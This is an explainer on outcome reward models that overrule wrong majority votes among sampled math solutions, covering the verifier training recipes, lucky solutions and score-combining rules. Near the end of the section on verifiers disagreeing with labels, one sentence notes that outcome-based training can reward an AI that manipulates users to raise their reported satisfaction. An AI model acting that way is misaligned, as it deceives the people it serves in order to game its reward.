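# Outcome-based reward models for verifying reasoning: overruling confidently wrong majority answers

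## Sampling many solutions, voting, and the confidently wrong majority

An outcome-based reward model, or outcome reward model (ORM), reads a worked solution to a problem and scores how likely its final answer is to be correct. It is mainly used to choose among many solutions that a language model has written to the same problem. A simpler method, which needs no second model, is to count the final answers and return the most common one. This works surprisingly well, but on some problems the most common answer is wrong. An ORM that can distinguish good reasoning from bad could then return a correct answer that only a minority of the solutions reached.

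A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by repeatedly predicting a token and appending it to the text. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible token, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses among them. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so it produces nearly the same solution to a problem every time. At higher temperatures it picks at random, with more likely tokens picked more often. Each token affects the ones after it, so two runs on the same problem can diverge early and reach different answers.

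Models do better on hard problems when they write out their working. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls this working a chain of thought, which is a series of intermediate reasoning steps that comes before the answer. A candidate solution is one chain of thought together with its final answer, and the generator is the model that writes it.

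Most of the evidence on voting and verifying comes from two sets of problems. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems with numerical answers, 1,319 of them in the test set. MATH contains harder competition problems whose answers may be fractions or algebraic expressions, and many studies use a 500-problem subset, MATH-500. A program can grade both by comparing the final answer with a stored key, so they are easy to use thousands of times. Both are now easy for good models. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, measured a 3.9% error rate on GSM8K for gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a vote among five samples. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested four reasoning models on MATH-500, and they got between 94.8% and 96.4% right on a single try.

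### Counting the answers

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, by Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google (2022), introduced the vote under the name self-consistency. The generator receives a few worked examples, then samples a batch of solutions to the new problem (40 in the paper, at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7). A parser extracts the final answer from each solution; for arithmetic, the paper's parser took the first number after the words "The answer is". The method ignores the reasoning and returns the answer that the most solutions reached. People call this a majority vote even when the winner holds well under half the votes.

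On GSM8K, the vote raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% with a single temperature-zero solution to 74.4%, without any additional training.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a problem usually has several valid routes to its one correct answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. In one of their GSM8K examples, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and the problem is to find how far he rode between them. PaLM's temperature-zero solution computed 60 − 20 = 40 and never used the 15 miles. The two sampled solutions printed in the paper both reached the correct answer, 25 miles. One subtracted both stretches from 60, and the other first located the second stop at mile 45.

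When mistakes are scattered across different answers, voting works much better than the accuracy of a single solution would suggest. If a generator reaches the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time, the vote still settles on the right answer, even though 70% of the solutions are wrong. This also happens on real problems. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 solutions to each MATH-500 problem from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. The right answer was the most common one on 45% of the problems, but it held more than half the votes on only 20%.

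### When a wrong answer is the likeliest one

If the generator reaches one particular wrong answer to a problem with probability 0.5, the right answer with probability 0.3, and answers that hardly ever repeat the rest of the time, then 100 independent samples will contain about 50 votes for the wrong answer and 30 for the right one. Chance can close this 20-vote gap, but not often, because the gap typically varies by about 9 votes. With 1,000 samples, the expected gap is 200 votes and the typical variation is only 28.

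| Samples | Chance that the right answer outpolls the favoured wrong one | Chance that at least one sample is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 9 | 19% | 96% |
| 40 | 6% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 1% | over 99.9% |

The two columns move in opposite directions as the number of samples grows. With enough samples, at least one solution is almost certainly correct, but the majority vote will almost certainly select a wrong answer.

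In *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) state the general result as a theorem. If some wrong answer is more probable than the right one, the probability that the vote returns the right answer goes to zero as the number of samples grows. By the law of large numbers, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the vote converges to the answer the generator produces most often, whether or not that answer is correct.

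As the number of samples grows, the vote quickly converges on the most probable answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. Let w be the probability of the leading wrong answer and r the probability of the right one. When w is larger than r, Li and Long bound the chance that a vote among b samples is right by (1 − (√w − √r)²) raised to the power b. With w = 0.5 and r = 0.3, the base is about 0.975, so the chance is at most 8% after 100 samples and 0.6% after 200. The table shows that the true figure at 100 samples is lower than this bound. When the right answer leads, the chance of a wrong vote also shrinks exponentially.

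A puzzling result in their own data led Yu and colleagues to their theorem. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write up to 30 solutions to problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and voting became less accurate once the batch grew past 15. Two of the three problems behaved as expected. On the third, the model answered 2 more often than the correct answer, 4, and every increase in the batch made the vote worse. Bahuguna (2026) calls this "backfire" in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, defining it as lower expected accuracy from 64 votes than from one sample. Althoubi reports that, in that work, voting backfired on 56.6% and 65.7% of a set of graduate-level science questions for the two small models tested, so voting can backfire on most questions when the material is hard enough.

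Wrong answers win the vote less often on MATH-500, though this is not rare for weaker set-ups. Li and Long drew nine solutions per problem and found a wrong answer ahead of the right one 28.4% of the time when gpt-4.1-mini wrote the solutions. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote them, the figure was 27.2%. They also cut off every solution at 1,024 tokens, which is short for competition mathematics and probably inflates both figures. For each model, the right answer appeared among the nine solutions but lost the vote on 6.6% of problems. Better selection could correct only these errors, since it cannot help when the right answer never appears. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found the right answer among 16 samples in 87.7% of cases, while the vote was right in 78.4%.

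A confidently wrong majority is a wrong final answer on which a large share of the candidates agree, though "large" has no agreed cutoff. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, point out that agreement measures how concentrated a model's answers are, and that high agreement on a wrong answer requires a single mistake to account for nearly all of them. The agreement needed to rule out a wrong answer therefore depends on how the errors are spread. If no wrong answer holds more than half of the total probability of error, then an answer with over half the votes (in the limit of many samples) must be right. If no wrong answer holds more than a third, over a third of the votes is enough. If all the errors give the same wrong answer, even a unanimous vote proves nothing. In the running example, the favoured mistake accounts for 0.5 of the 0.7 total error probability,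 so the threshold is 71% agreement, which the wrong answer's 50% doesn't reach. However, computing this threshold requires the answer key.

### Why samples go wrong together

Henry's bike trip shows one way that a mistake can become popular. The clause about the second stop is easy to skip, and everyone who skips it gets 40. PaLM skipped it in one solution, and other samples corrected the error. If a model skipped it in most of its solutions, the majority answer would be 40. Tempting shortcuts can also lead many solutions to the same wrong answer. A price that rises by 20% and then falls by 20% ends up 4% lower, but solvers who assume the two changes cancel all answer 0%.

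*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) analyzes how shared causes affect a vote. Let S be everything the voters have in common, and let p(S) be the chance that any one of them is right given S. Once S is fixed, the voters err independently. As more voters are added, the share of right votes approaches p(S), whatever the long-run average may be. With two possible answers, the majority therefore ends up wrong exactly as often as p(S) falls below one half, and adding voters cannot push the error rate below that frequency.

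When repeated samples from one model vote, the main thing they have in common is the problem. Suppose 80% of the problems on a two-answer test are easy, with each sample right with probability 0.9, and the other 20% are hard, with each sample right with probability 0.3. A single sample errs 22% of the time. Unlimited voting lowers the error rate only to 20%, because the majority answers every easy problem correctly and every hard one incorrectly.

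A formula from survey statistics often comes up here. If γ is the correlation between two voters' chances of being right, then n voters carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones, which is never more than 1/γ. At γ = 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. Bay and Yearick warn against using this limit to explain why votes fail, because the formula measures how precisely a batch of samples estimates an average accuracy, not whether the most common answer is right. Suppose the success rate on the hard problems in the test above rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The correlation is then about 0.11, so any number of voters is equivalent to at most about nine independent ones. A large enough vote still gets every problem right, because no problem has a success rate below one half.

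They also checked whether something besides the problem, such as a good or bad run of the program, was making the samples correlated. Across five separate sessions, each problem's success rate varied barely more than sampling noise would explain. The samples for any one problem are therefore close to independent draws, and they fail together because they all come from the same lopsided distribution.

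Better reasoning makes wrong majorities less common, but it also makes wrong answers more likely to agree. Althoubi tested Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning using the same weights. Switching reasoning on cut the share of problems on which most samples were wrong by a factor of 2.7 on average. In all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks, it also raised the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem matched. For the 8-billion-parameter version on MATH-500, that probability rose from 0.379 to 0.509.

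### Agreement is not what the model says about itself

Here "confidently wrong" always refers to agreement among a batch of solutions, not to the confidence a model states in writing, such as "I am 95% sure". Solutions can all reach the same answer even when the model expresses doubt in each one, and ten solutions written with near-certainty can reach ten different answers.

Agreement among samples is a decent indicator of whether an answer is correct. Wang and colleagues found that on GSM8K the share of samples behind the winning answer correlated with accuracy, and they suggested using low agreement as a sign that the model is uncertain. The indicator fails when most samples agree on the same wrong answer, because the vote count then looks normal.

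One way to look for those exceptions is to weight votes by the generator's own signals, most obviously the probabilities it assigns to its solutions. Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the solution's probability, adjusted for length, and got 74.1% on GSM8K against 74.4% for the plain count. PaLM gave its right and wrong solutions nearly the same probability. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by signals such as answer probability, solution length and hedging words, across eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations beat the plain count by a statistically significant margin. The weighted vote nearly always picked the same answer as the plain count, and when it differed it was right 56.3% of the time. For one model, a high probability on the final answer was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on.

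Wang and colleagues remark in a footnote that this weakness explains why earlier groups had trained separate models to re-rank solutions. Such a model can use the reasoning, which the count discards. The solution that ends at 40 miles never mentions the 15 miles, and this fault is visible however many times the solution is repeated. A model that judges candidate solutions without seeing the reference answer is called a verifier, and an outcome reward model is a verifier trained only on whether past solutions ended at the right answer. If it scores the thirty 25-mile solutions far enough above the fifty 40-mile ones, the smaller group can win. If it misses the same clause as the generator, it will give all fifty a high score.

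## Training a verifier from final answers

A verifier can learn to notice the missing 15 miles only from examples of good and bad solutions, and paying people to mark thousands of them is expensive. For an outcome reward model, a program can label the solutions by checking each final answer against a key. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) set out the method that later outcome verifiers adapt. The OpenAI paper also introduced GSM8K, whose roughly 7,500 training problems supplied the data.

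### From answer key to labelled solutions

Cobbe and colleagues used GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, in versions with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The recipe has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the generator on the human-written solutions for two epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training set.
2. Sample 100 solutions to every training problem at temperature 0.7. Label a solution 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. This yields about 750,000 labelled solutions.
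3. Train a second model, the verifier, on those solutions for one epoch.

At test time, the generator produces 100 solutions to a new problem, the verifier scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. This is called best-of-N selection.

Two epochs is a short training run, but longer training reduces coverage, the share of problems the generator solves at least once in 100 tries. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned the 6B model for 100 epochs, its coverage peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply, even though its accuracy on a single try kept rising almost throughout. Repeated passes over the same data make the model overconfident, so its samples cluster on a few solutions. This does little harm when only one answer is needed, but a verifier can't pick a correct solution that the generator never writes, and it learns very little from a hundred near-copies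 of one mistake. Overtraining presumably also produces more confidently wrong majorities, since it concentrates the samples whether or not the most common answer is right.

The generator also has to write out its reasoning steps. When the 6B model was trained to output only the final answer, its accuracy dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%.

The paper's examples, which the authors call slightly cherry-picked, include a problem about how much food a kennel needs in a week for three German Shepherds that each eat 5 kg a day and two bulldogs that each eat 3 kg. The fine-tuned 175B model, answering once, computed 5 × 7 + 3 × 7 = 56, which leaves out the number of dogs of each breed. With a verifier choosing among 100 solutions, both the 6B and the 175B systems returned a solution that counted the dogs and reached 147.

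### What the verifier outputs

The verifier is a language model. Cobbe and colleagues usually started it from the fine-tuned generator, which worked slightly better than starting from the original GPT-3. At every position, a language model computes a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary. Cobbe and colleagues reserved one special token for the verdict and turned its logit z into a score, s = az + b. The verifier adds only the parameters a and b, and the other tokens remain available for ordinary text prediction.

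Training pushes the score s towards the label c, which is 1 or 0. The default loss was the squared error, (s − c)². Replacing it with cross-entropy, −c log s − (1 − c) log(1 − s), made a negligible difference, even though cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

The verifier made a prediction after every token of the solution, always with the final outcome as the target. This task is noisy because a good first step gets the target 0 if the solution goes wrong later. Predicting only once, at the end of the solution, is simpler, and a verifier trained that way improved faster at first but soon began to overfit. The token-level verifier overtook it and was still improving late in training. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that predicting throughout encourages the verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorising the final answer. Each training problem appears with 100 solutions,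 so a verifier can lower its loss by memorising that the kennel answer is 147.

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, helps prevent this kind of memorising. A 20% dropout rate raised the end-only verifier to about the level of the token-level verifier, which improved only slightly.

They also kept training the verifier to predict text. Half of its training data was ordinary language data, so they repeated the original solutions 100 times to match the number of sampled ones, and they added the two losses together. The combined objective worked better than the verification loss alone. They suggest that a model with a better grasp of how solutions are written can tell them apart better.

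### How much the verifier added

Trained on the full dataset, the 6B model with a verifier slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175B model. Cobbe and colleagues equate this gain to a 30-fold increase in model size. But the smaller system used roughly seven times as much computation at test time, counting parameters per token, because it generated and scored 100 solutions while the larger one answered once. There was also no majority-vote baseline, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the verifier and how much from sampling 100 times.

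With few training problems, verification was no better than fine-tuning, probably because the verifier memorised answers before it learned anything general about reasoning. The 175B verifiers needed fewer training problems than the 6B ones to outperform fine-tuning. Sampling more candidate solutions at test time improved accuracy up to about 400 candidates, after which accuracy declined. Voting among the top-ranked solutions was more accurate than taking the single best.

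One ablation varied the two models' sizes separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues infer that the verifier may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking the solution thoroughly. They may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence because a larger generator writes more correct solutions, so even a random choice among its candidates would be right more often. The result does show that a verifier can be useful without being able to solve the problems as well as the generator does.

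### Later outcome verifiers

Two later studies kept the outcome label but changed the setup. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) used a 70B model on GSM8K. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used verifiers built from the base GPT-4 model on the harder MATH problems.

| | Solutions per training problem | Sampling temperature | Where the verifier predicts | Dropout |
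|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | 100 | 0.7 | After every token | None by default |
| Uesato and colleagues | 96 | 1.0 | After every step | 10% |
| Lightman and colleagues | 100 | 1.0 | After every token | None |

Uesato and colleagues train their verifier to predict the word "correct" or "incorrect" after each line of working. The labels are still outcome labels, because every line of a solution gets the same one. Training the verifier took about 20 times as many steps as fine-tuning the generator, which they attribute partly to the sparse signal of one labelled token per line.

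Lightman and colleagues dropped the text-prediction loss. During training, their verifier predicts after every token whether the solution is correct, but at test time they use only the score at the last token. Most other settings made little difference within a reasonable range. Adding solutions from a set heavily weighted towards convincing wrong answers did not improve the verifier.

An outcome label of 0 indicates that something in the solution is wrong, but not where, and this limit matters more as problems get harder. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so one more 0 adds little information.

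### What the score estimates

Suppose that the verifier cannot distinguish the solutions in some group, so it gives them all the same score s. If a share p of them are labeled 1, its average squared error is p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s², which is smallest when s = p. Cross-entropy is also smallest there. The ideal score partway through a solution is therefore the probability that a solution with that beginning will reach the right answer. After the last token, it is the probability that the answer given is right.

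This probability depends on the generator. If a strong generator reaches the correct answer from a clumsy opening 80% of the time and a weak one only 30% of the time, the same opening should score 0.8 for the strong generator and 0.3 for the weak one.

Cobbe and colleagues coloured the text of a few hand-picked solutions by score to show how the score changes as a solution proceeds. In one correct solution, the score starts uncertain and climbs. In another solution, it starts high and falls after the total spending is given as $64 when it should be 64 + 16 + 8 = $88.

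### Lucky solutions

The label depends only on the final answer, so the program also assigns 1 to a lucky solution, which reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. Uesato and colleagues give an example about a boat that takes on two litres of water for every ten feet rowed. The solution correctly finds that the boat travels 80 feet, then misplaces the decimal point and concludes that it took on 1.6 litres. It then gives its final answer as 16, which is correct.

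Solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning are common. With majority voting, Uesato and colleagues found at least one bad step in 11.4% of solutions with correct answers from a generator fine-tuned on human-written working, and in 19.8% of those from a generator trained only on final answers. The second figure is uncertain, ranging from 7.9% to 31.7% depending on whether both human raters had to agree on an error. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), using Anthropic's Claude as the judge, found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of correct responses from a newer model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

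*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies the flaws found by hand in one small model's output. Some solutions test a few cases and assume the pattern holds in general. Others apply a transformation without checking that its conditions are met, or get the right number by coincidence. In a "miracle step", the correct expression appears without derivation after confused working.

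Lucky solutions in the training data can teach the verifier to favour unreliable reasoning, even though choosing a lucky solution at test time still gives the right answer. Suppose that guessing a pattern from a few cases gives the right answer on 70% of the training problems where the generator tries it. A verifier that recognises this habit, but can't tell when it is safe, will score it at about 0.7. On a new problem where the pattern breaks down, most of the candidates may make the same guess and each score about 0.7, so the careful minority has to score well above that to win. A one-off coincidence is less harmful because it gives the verifier no habit to learn.

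Lightman and colleagues measured the effect of labeling solutions by their final answers. They trained small verifiers on identical sets of solutions, with up to 200 per problem, and changed only the labels. One series used labels from the answer key, and another used right-or-wrong labels for whole solutions from a large verifier trained on step labels. The second series was noticeably better at choosing among candidate solutions. The researchers attribute this to the large verifier's better handling of solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, though they also say that MATH arguably exaggerates the problem.

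### When the verifier disagrees with its own labels

One of the faulty solutions that Cobbe and colleagues coloured by verifier score had reached the right answer but still received a low score. That score was an error according to the outcome label, but they considered it correct.

Uesato and colleagues found the same tendency in a larger sample. They had people mark the first major mistake in each of 162 solutions, 913 steps in all, and compared these marks with the predictions of a verifier trained only on outcome labels. Over all steps, the predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels 77% of the time.

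Some of this gap should appear anyway, because a verifier reading only the early steps of a solution can't foresee a later mistake. If those steps are sound but the final answer is wrong, the step labels mark them "correct" and the outcome labels mark them "incorrect". A second comparison avoids this problem by using only the last step, where the two kinds of label can differ only if the solution reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning. The verifier still agreed more with the step labels, so it must have marked most of these lucky solutions as incorrect, though there can't have been many among the 162 solutions.

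Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer internally and comparing it with the solution's answer. They also found that choosing solutions with the verifier cut the share of right-answer solutions containing a bad step from 11.4% to 4.4%, which supports this explanation. A verifier that assessed only final answers would not favour the sound solutions among those with right answers.

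Training on answers can therefore produce some checking of reasoning, which is encouraging for overruling a wrong majority. But the paper warns that this may be particular to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. In other settings bad behaviour can improve the outcome, as when manipulating users raises the satisfaction they report. Even within mathematics, the 26.28% figure for Qwen2.5-Math-7B suggests that wrong steps lead to right answers more often than they did on GSM8K in 2022, so the 85% figure shouldn't be applied to harder problems without a new measurement.

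### Learning from pairs

The original recipe judges every solution separately. An alternative is to show the verifier a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem and train it to prefer the correct one. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, do this with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method developed for training models on human preferences. Their verifier V starts as a copy of a fine-tuned model G. For a problem x with a correct solution y⁺ and an incorrect one y⁻, the loss is

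−log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where r(y) = β log [V(y | x) / G(y | x)].

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close V stays to G. Training makes correct solutions more probable under V, and incorrect ones less probable, than they were under G. At test time, the score is the probability that V assigns to the solution. Wang and colleagues found the generator's own probabilities useless for weighting votes, so the score's usefulness comes from the preference training.

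V-STaR also collects its training data over three rounds, with the current generator writing 16 solutions per problem in each. The correct solutions go into the next generator's training set, and all of them go into the verifier's. Later rounds therefore give the verifier mistakes that are harder to spot, because they come from better generators. Using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Hosseini and colleagues report accuracy 6 to 17 percentage points above earlier self-improvement and verification methods in mathematics. Three rounds of 16 solutions also beat one round of 48, so the gain did not come from the amount of data alone.

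On the same data, a verifier built to the older recipe could not make effective use of more than four candidates on GSM8K. Hosseini and colleagues trained both verifiers with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Cobbe and colleagues' fully trained verifiers kept improving up to 400 candidates, so the weaker result may be due to LoRA as much as to the loss. The DPO verifier's ability to solve problems began to degrade after a small number of updates, so it can't also serve as the generator.

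Most pair-trained verifiers output a plain score r and use the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻). *AceMath* (2024) applies it to six solutions per problem, reading the score from the last token through one added layer. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, give a fuller recipe for a verifier with only 1.5 billion parameters:

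- They took 32,000 mathematics problems and collected one solution to each from ten reasoning models.
- They deleted the long private reasoning that such models write before their solutions, and graded the final answers automatically.
- They discarded problems that all ten models got right or all ten got wrong, since these offer no pairs to compare.
- They trained for one epoch on 11,420 groups of solutions, comparing every correct solution in a group with every incorrect one. A small penalty kept the scores near zero.

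Training on pairs of solutions to the same problem suits the task of choosing among candidates. A verifier trained on one solution at a time can lower its loss by learning which problems are hard, which doesn't help it rank solutions to the same problem. However, the scores from pairwise training don't estimate the probability that a solution is correct. Adding 5 to the score of every solution to a problem leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, so solutions to different problems with the same score may not be equally likely to be correct.

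Whether training on pairs works better in practice is unsettled. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites a comparison in which Bradley–Terry produced the best outcome verifiers. *HSRM* (2026), which scores solutions from a model's internal activations, also found Bradley–Terry better than cross-entropy on both GSM8K and MATH-500, with 85.93% accuracy on GSM8K when choosing among eight candidates. But *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025), which also uses internal activations, got its highest average accuracy on MATH from cross-entropy, with pairwise DPO slightly lower. Since two similar methods did best with different losses, the choice of loss probably matters less than the training data.

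### Keeping up with the generator

An outcome score depends on the generator, so a verifier can go out of date when the generator improves or is replaced. The usual remedy is "on-policy" training, which means training the verifier on solutions from the model it will score.

The clearest recent test comes from Meta's *Reasoning over mathematical objects*. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of a 32B judge to grade solutions as correct or incorrect, changing only which model had written the solutions. They then used each judge to reward a small generator, Qwen3-1.7B, during training, and measured the generator's average accuracy on five mathematics competitions.

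| Solutions used to train the judge | Generator's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| The generator's own | 43.41% |
| A weaker model's (Llama-3.1-8B) | 41.08% |
| A stronger model's (Qwen3-8B) | 40.41% |
| None (judge used as it was) | 41.88% |

Training the judge on another model's solutions gave slightly worse results than leaving it untrained, even though all three trained judges had improved at grading the kind of solutions they trained on. The gaps are only two or three points, and this judge writes out its reasoning and supplies training rewards, so the result may not carry over fully to a scalar verifier that picks among finished candidates. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 1.7B judge on its own solutions, the generator also did slightly worse, ending up at 37.79%, against 38.84% with the untrained judge.

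*PAG* (2025) found a similar result for a 1.5B verifier that also writes out its reasoning. Training on fresh solutions led to higher final accuracy on MATH-500 than training on a fixed set collected at the start. In software engineering, *SWE-RM* (2025) found that a mixture of solutions from the model under test and Claude Sonnet 4 worked best overall. Using only solutions from the model under test sometimes gave better results on a single measure, but the mixture gave a better balance between ranking solutions and calibrating scores.

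Montgomery and colleagues also trained on a mixture of solutions from ten models, including the generator used in their tests. Retraining the verifier as the generator improves doesn't always help. When Uesato and colleagues improved their fine-tuned generator over several rounds, retraining the verifier each time made no significant difference in preliminary experiments, so they kept the old one.

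## Turning verifier scores into a final answer or an abstention

A verifier scores every candidate solution, but the system has to return one answer, and it can use the scores to choose that answer in several ways. Suppose a generator writes ten solutions to a problem. Six reach answer A and score 0.2 each, three reach B and score 0.7 each, and one reaches C and scores 0.9. A majority vote returns A, and picking the highest-scored solution returns C. Summing the scores for each answer gives 1.2 for A, 2.1 for B and 0.9 for C, so that rule returns B.

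The best choice depends on how reliable the verifier is compared with the vote, and on whether the two tend to be wrong on the same problems.

### Six rules applied to the same ten solutions

In the table, N is the number of candidates, n(a) is the number that reach answer a, m(a) is the average score of those candidates, and s is the score of a single candidate. Each rule computes a value for every answer and returns the answer with the largest value.

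| Rule | Number computed for answer a | A | B | C | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | n(a) | 6 | 3 | 1 | A |
| Best-of-N | Highest s among a's candidates | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | C |
| Weighted vote | Sum of s, which equals n(a) × m(a) | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.9 | B |
| Vote among the top 4 | a's candidates among the 4 highest-scored | 0 | 3 | 1 | B |
| Log-odds vote | Sum of ln(s / (1 − s)) | −8.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 | B |
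| Pessimistic rule | m(a) − 0.5 × ln N / (n(a) + 1) | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.32 | B |

Majority voting uses only the counts, and best-of-N uses only the scores. The other four methods use both, and they all select B here only because of the numbers chosen.

*Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proposed the weighted vote for cases where most solutions are wrong and a minority are correct. Uesato and colleagues use the same sum to choose the answer, then return the highest-scored solution that reaches it, so the user also sees the working.

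Cobbe and colleagues tried a vote among the top candidates, in which only the k highest-scored solutions count. Setting k to 1 gives best-of-N, and setting it to N gives the plain vote. In the example, this rule returns B when k is 3 to 6 and A when k is 8 or more, with ties at 2 and 7.

The log-odds vote treats a low score as evidence against an answer. Since ln(s / (1 − s)) is zero at 0.5, positive above it and negative below it, each extra solution with a score of 0.2 lowers A's total further. Under the weighted vote, the same extra solutions help A, and five more would put it ahead of B.

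The pessimistic rule comes from *Heimdall* (2025). An average score over one solution varies much more than an average over six, so the rule subtracts a penalty that shrinks as more solutions reach the same answer. The table uses the version Montgomery and colleagues tested, with their preferred penalty strength of 0.5. In the example, the rule picks C at strengths below about 0.35 and A at strengths above about 2.03. As the strength grows without limit, the rule becomes the majority vote.

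Every rule except best-of-N needs a program that can tell when two final answers are the same. If B's three solutions gave their answer as 0.5, 1/2 and 50%, and the program failed to match them, each version would have a total of only 0.7 and A would win the weighted vote. Uesato and colleagues point out that this dependence makes voting rules less general. Best-of-N also works for an essay or a proof, where no two candidates end in the same short string.

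### How much better the minority must score

Under the weighted vote, B overrides A when n(B) × m(B) is larger than n(A) × m(A). Dividing both sides by n(B) × m(A) gives the condition

m(B) / m(A) > n(A) / n(B).

An answer with fewer votes than A beats A only if its average score exceeds A's by a larger factor than A's vote count exceeds its own. B's average is 3.5 times A's, and A has twice as many votes as B, so B wins. C's average is 4.5 times A's, but A has six times as many votes as C, so C loses to A.

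Since the scores lie between 0 and 1, a high score can offset only a limited number of votes. If the majority's solutions average 0.5, a minority answer whose solutions all score 1 still loses when the majority has more than twice as many votes. A large majority can therefore be overturned only if the verifier gives its solutions low scores. C, with its score of 0.9, would beat A only if A's solutions averaged below 0.15.

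Suppose fifty of a hundred solutions to the bike-trip problem reach 40 miles and thirty reach the correct 25, a vote ratio of 1.67. The correct answer would win if its solutions averaged a score of 0.6 and the wrong ones averaged 0.3, a ratio of 2, but not if the wrong ones averaged 0.4, a ratio of 1.5.

More sampling doesn't change which of these situations a problem is in. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, derived what each rule converges to as the number of samples grows. The plain vote converges to the most probable answer, and the weighted vote converges to the answer with the highest product of probability and average score. If the ten solutions in the example reflect the true proportions, these products are 0.12 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.09 for C, so more sampling makes the weighted vote more likely to return B. But if the verifier's preference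 for the right answer is too weak, a wrong answer can have the highest product, and more sampling then makes the weighted vote more likely to return that answer. The same happens with the plain vote when a wrong answer is the most probable.

Best-of-N behaves differently because it depends on the highest scores. If each answer's scores follow a bell curve, as Nguyen and colleagues assume, the answer with the widest spread eventually wins as more solutions are sampled, whatever its average. Suppose a right answer's scores average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a wrong answer's average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With a few solutions to each, the right answer usually has the top score. With about thirty to each, the two top scores both average roughly 0.9, and beyond that the wrong answer tends to lead. Real scores can't go above 1, so the bell curve is only a rough guide,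 and if the averages are far apart, the wrong answer may overtake only at sample sizes too large to matter. Still, this effect helps explain why Cobbe and colleagues' verifier became less accurate beyond 400 candidates.

The weighted vote also needs scores with a meaningful zero point. Adding 1 to all ten scores leaves best-of-N unchanged, but it changes the sums to 7.2 for A, 5.1 for B and 1.9 for C, so A wins the weighted vote. Scores from pairwise training have no fixed zero, so they can be used directly for best-of-N but need one set before a weighted vote.

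### What combining adds

Li and colleagues compared the vote, the verifier alone and the weighted vote on the same candidates. They sampled 100 solutions to each problem, 20 from each of five prompts, using three OpenAI models of the time. Their verifier was DeBERTa-v3-large, a text classifier far smaller than the generators, trained on final-answer labels for solutions to just 1,000 problems per task. CLUTRR, in the last row, tests whether a model can work out family relationships from short stories.

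| Generator and task | Majority vote | Verifier alone | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci, GSM8K | 21.3% | 27.0% | 30.6% |
| text-davinci-002, GSM8K | 61.3% | 62.7% | 68.9% |
| code-davinci-002, GSM8K | 80.0% | 65.9% | 82.3% |
| code-davinci-002, CLUTRR | 43.8% | 95.9% | 95.9% |

With the strongest generator on GSM8K, choosing the solution the verifier scored highest (best-of-N) did 14 points worse than the majority vote. Weighting the same votes by the verifier's scores did 2.3 points better than the vote, so the scores still held useful information. A small verifier occasionally gives a bad solution a high score. With 100 candidates, one such mistake is enough to make best-of-N pick the wrong solution, but in a weighted vote it is only one of the 100 scores being summed. Montgomery and colleagues found the same pattern with a newer generator on AIME 2025, a US mathematics competition,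 where best-of-32 did worse than the vote and the weighted vote did better.

On CLUTRR, the vote was wrong more often than right and the verifier was nearly perfect. Combining them did not improve accuracy, and for the davinci generator it reduced accuracy slightly, from 93.2% to 92.5%.

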